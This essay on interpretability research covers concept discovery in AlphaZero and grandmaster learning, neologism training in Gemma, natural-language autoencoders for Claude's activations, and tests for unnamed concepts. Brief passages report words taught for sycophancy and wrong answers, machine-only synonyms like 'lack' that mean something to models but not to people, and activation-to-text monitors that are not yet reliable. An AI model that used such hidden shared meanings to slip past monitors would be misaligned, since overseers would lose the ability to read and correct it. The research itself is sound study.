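Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for chess concepts without starting from a list of chess terms. AlphaZero uses a network to suggest moves and estimate who is winning, and combines it with a search through possible continuations.

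1. From AlphaZero's own games, take positions where two late versions of the program, one stronger than the other, prefer different moves.
2. Compare the line of play that the search chooses with lines that it rejects, and find a direction in the network that separates them.
3. Find other positions that fit the direction, and use some of them to train an earlier version of AlphaZero that seldom picks the same moves as the final one. Keep the direction if the earlier version then does better on the rest.
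4. Keep the direction only if activations from AlphaZero's games reproduce it more accurately than activations from grandmasters' games do.

In the second step, *z*⁺ and *z*⁻ are the network's activations after the same number of moves in the chosen and rejected lines. The method finds the direction *v* that solves

minimise ‖*v*‖₁ such that *v* · *z*⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻ after every move

Minimising ‖*v*‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of the weights, keeps most of them at zero. The inequality is reversed for plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece. The third step removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates and the fourth removed 27.1 per cent of the remainder, leaving less than 2 per cent.

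Four grandmasters, who had each won some kind of world championship title, then tried to learn 13 of the concepts. Each attempted four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, saw AlphaZero's preferred continuations for them, and then attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody named or described the concepts to them. An answer was correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
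|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

The "7 of 15" may be a misprint, because the stated gain of 6 percentage points fits 7 of 16.

All four improved, but the evidence is weaker than the total suggests. Scores rose for eight concepts, fell for two and stayed the same for three. If rises and falls were equally likely, eight or more of the ten changes would be rises about 5 per cent of the time. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. With whole-number changes in this pattern, the standard error across the 13 concepts must be at least about 0.3, so the result is probably much less certain than reported.

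The study also lacked a comparison group of grandmasters who studied other AlphaZero positions. The third step included such a comparison for the network, which learned much less from random positions than from positions that illustrated a concept. The grandmasters may simply have learned to expect surprising moves. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility, though they think it less likely for players who routinely look for unusual ideas, and they call the study a proof of concept. But the scores may understate what the players learned. The preprint *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) reports that the grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their final comments and then chose a different one.

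It is also hard to tell whether the concepts were new. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first put the bishop on a different square, provoking a pawn advance, and then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. The advanced pawn weakened the black king enough for White to sacrifice the queen later. Chess players already know about provoking weaknesses, and Schut and colleagues say the novelty is in how AlphaZero combined familiar ideas. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterward.

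Schut and colleagues compared the same direction with concepts that people had already labelled. One of the two most strongly linked to it was "space", which means control of more of the board. A method that had to choose from a list of chess terms might therefore have called the direction "space". The label would be partly right, but it wouldn't help a player find the bishop move or the queen sacrifice.

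The fourth step is only a rough test of novelty, since a concept that grandmasters know but rarely get to use could pass it. Schut and colleagues add that any description in words will resemble existing concepts, because words come from existing ideas. This makes the case for new words hard to test, because if a description in old words seems adequate, either the concept was not new or the description leaves out what was new about it. The grandmasters learned from puzzles alone, so people may be able to acquire a concept before it has a name.

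### Teaching new words to language models

Hewitt and colleagues propose a way to coin words that a language model can use. They add a word to the model's vocabulary and train only the new word's *embedding*, the list of numbers that represents it inside the model.

The researchers tried this on one machine concept, a model's own idea of a good answer. Google's model Gemma scored its own answers, and the researchers trained a new word on the contrast between the highest and lowest scores. When they used the new word to ask for "extremely" good answers in this sense, Gemma gave the results an average score of 3.8 out of 5, compared with 3.2 when they asked for the opposite. Gemma wrote an effusive recipe in response to the word but refused the opposite request. The experiment shows that the method can capture a model's preference, but the ordinary English word "effusive" describes much of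 the result.

In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) later tested whether a model could explain such words. They taught a small version of Gemma seven new words for behaviour such as flattering the user or giving wrong answers. They asked Gemma what each word meant, then replaced the word in the prompt with Gemma's explanation. The score measures what share of the difference between Gemma's normal answers and the training examples each prompt reproduced.

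| What the prompt contained | Average over seven concepts |
|---|---|
| The new word | 92% |
| A long description based on Gemma's explanations | 83% |
| The best single synonym Gemma gave | 39% |

These results support the longer-phrase view better than the case for new words, since a paragraph of English did nearly as well as the learned word and much better than any single English word. But all seven concepts already had plain English descriptions. A harder concept was "likely", meaning answers that a stronger model, Gemini, would rate as more probable than a reference answer. The new word produced such answers 67 per cent of the time, compared with 28 per cent when the prompt contained examples instead. The experiment did not include a written description of "likely", so it is unclear whether one would have worked.

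Some of Gemma's explanations worked on models but would mislead people. For a new word that meant "in a single sentence", Gemma offered "lack" as one synonym. Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut its average response from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut Gemini's median response from 37 sentences to 4, although Gemini had not been trained on the new word. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues call such words *machine-only synonyms*. "Lack" is an ordinary English word, but a person who saw it as the label for this behaviour would not guess that it meant brevity.

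Long descriptions can also mislead, because they can reproduce an effect without identifying the concept. The one for wrong answers was an instruction to reply with random words or strings of characters. It scored 127 per cent, more than the new word itself, because gibberish is certainly wrong. But a reader would probably expect plausible-looking mistakes, which are a different behaviour.

### Turning activations into text

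In 2026, researchers began to use tools that describe a language model's activations in whole paragraphs. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of the model under study. The *verbaliser* receives an activation *h* and writes a text *z*. The *reconstructor*, *R*, sees only the text and tries to recover the activation. Training reduces the average of

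‖*h* − *R*(*z*)‖²

so the verbaliser has to write texts that carry as much information about the activation as possible. After training, the texts recover 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the activations.

The tool has led to at least one discovery that researchers could check. An early version of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The tool's texts suggested that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker, and they mentioned Russian well before the model began writing in it. This led the researchers to faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the answers.

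They also tested whether editing a text would change the model's behaviour. When Claude was about to end a rhyme with "rabbit", they replaced "rabbit" in the text with "mouse" and changed related words to match. They then converted the original and edited texts back into activations and added the difference between the two to the model's own activation. The rhyme changed as intended about half the time.

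The texts are often wrong about details. For example, when a passage mentions a historical dynasty, the text may name a king who is not in the passage. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find that general themes are more reliable than specifics, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs at several neighbouring words.

Free text removes the fixed list, since the verbaliser can write any sentence, but it brings in a language model's habits. When the researchers started from plain copies of the model, the verbaliser wrote nonsense, so they first trained it to reproduce another Claude model's summaries of the preceding text. The style of those summaries, short paragraphs with bold headings, lasted through the rest of training, and their choice of content may have too. Summaries usually cover topic and tone, so the verbaliser might leave out a feature that tracked, say, the spacing between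 repeated words.

The training objective also does not require the words to mean the same thing to people as they do to the reconstructor. The researchers rely on the early summaries and a penalty during training to keep the texts readable. But the example of "lack" shows that models can share a meaning people would miss, and a readable text could contain such words without anyone noticing. The 20 to 40 per cent of variation that the texts do not recover might include concepts the verbaliser cannot express, or just details too fine for a few paragraphs.

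The Jacobian lens, another recent tool that keeps a fixed list, reads a language model's intermediate activations as tokens from the model's own vocabulary. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a version that more reliably finds the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning, partly by filtering out spurious tokens. A model's token vocabulary is much longer than Broden's, but no single token means "grass near an animal".

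Jack Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved from trying to explain networks completely to safety work that can help within 18 months, partly because models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning. Anthropic now runs monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, although the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. A rough theme may be enough to flag a conversation for closer checks, but identifying the concept behind a unit requires more precision.

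### Four tests for an unnamed concept

If a concept does not need a name, researchers need other ways to decide whether a unit or direction represents a concept. The evidence so far suggests four tests.

| Test | What to do | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent response | Predict the response to inputs that nobody used to form the hypothesis | A mixture of two concepts can respond consistently to both |
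| Recurrence | Look for a counterpart in a separately trained network | Similar training data can produce the same quirk twice |
| Predictable effect | Strengthen or remove the activity and check for the expected change | A large alteration can disrupt the network in general |
| Learnability | Teach people with examples, test them on new ones, and include a comparison group | People can memorise an arbitrary rule, or fail to learn a real concept |

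Schut and colleagues ran versions of two of these tests, but only on concepts that people had already labelled. To test for consistent response, they checked whether directions learned from some positions still worked on new ones. In one late layer, the directions worked 99 per cent of the time for concepts about which pieces were on the board, 92 per cent for strategic themes, and 76 per cent for concepts taken from the chess program Stockfish.

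To test for a predictable effect, they replaced the activations *z* with

(1 − *α*)*z* + *αβ*(‖*z*‖ / ‖*v*‖)*v*

where *α* and *β* control how strongly the direction *v* counts. Strengthening the direction for a strategic theme could help AlphaZero's network solve more puzzles on that theme, and the directions that worked best on new positions helped most. This is good evidence that the method can recover known concepts. The researchers do not report the same test for the new concepts they taught to the grandmasters.

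Checking whether a concept recurs in a separately trained network is probably the most useful test for ruling out mixtures. If cars and beds share a unit by accident, another network is unlikely to pair them again. The earlier version of AlphaZero does not count as a separate network, because it was an earlier stage of the same program and learned the concepts from the later one. With sparse autoencoders, a concept may fail to recur because of the autoencoder itself. Barez and colleagues list this instability as a known problem, since the features can change when training starts from a different random state.

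If people can learn a concept, that should count in its favour, but their failure to learn it shouldn't rule it out. One grandmaster solved a puzzle about playing for space while a pawn behind, then missed AlphaZero's move in a later puzzle on the same concept. Schut and colleagues suggest that the concept may be inherently difficult or need more examples. Requiring every concept to be learnable by people would exclude by definition the machine concepts that Hewitt and colleagues are looking for.

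None of the tests requires a concept list, so researchers could apply them to the units that network dissection leaves unlabelled. High-low frequency detectors do well on the first two tests.
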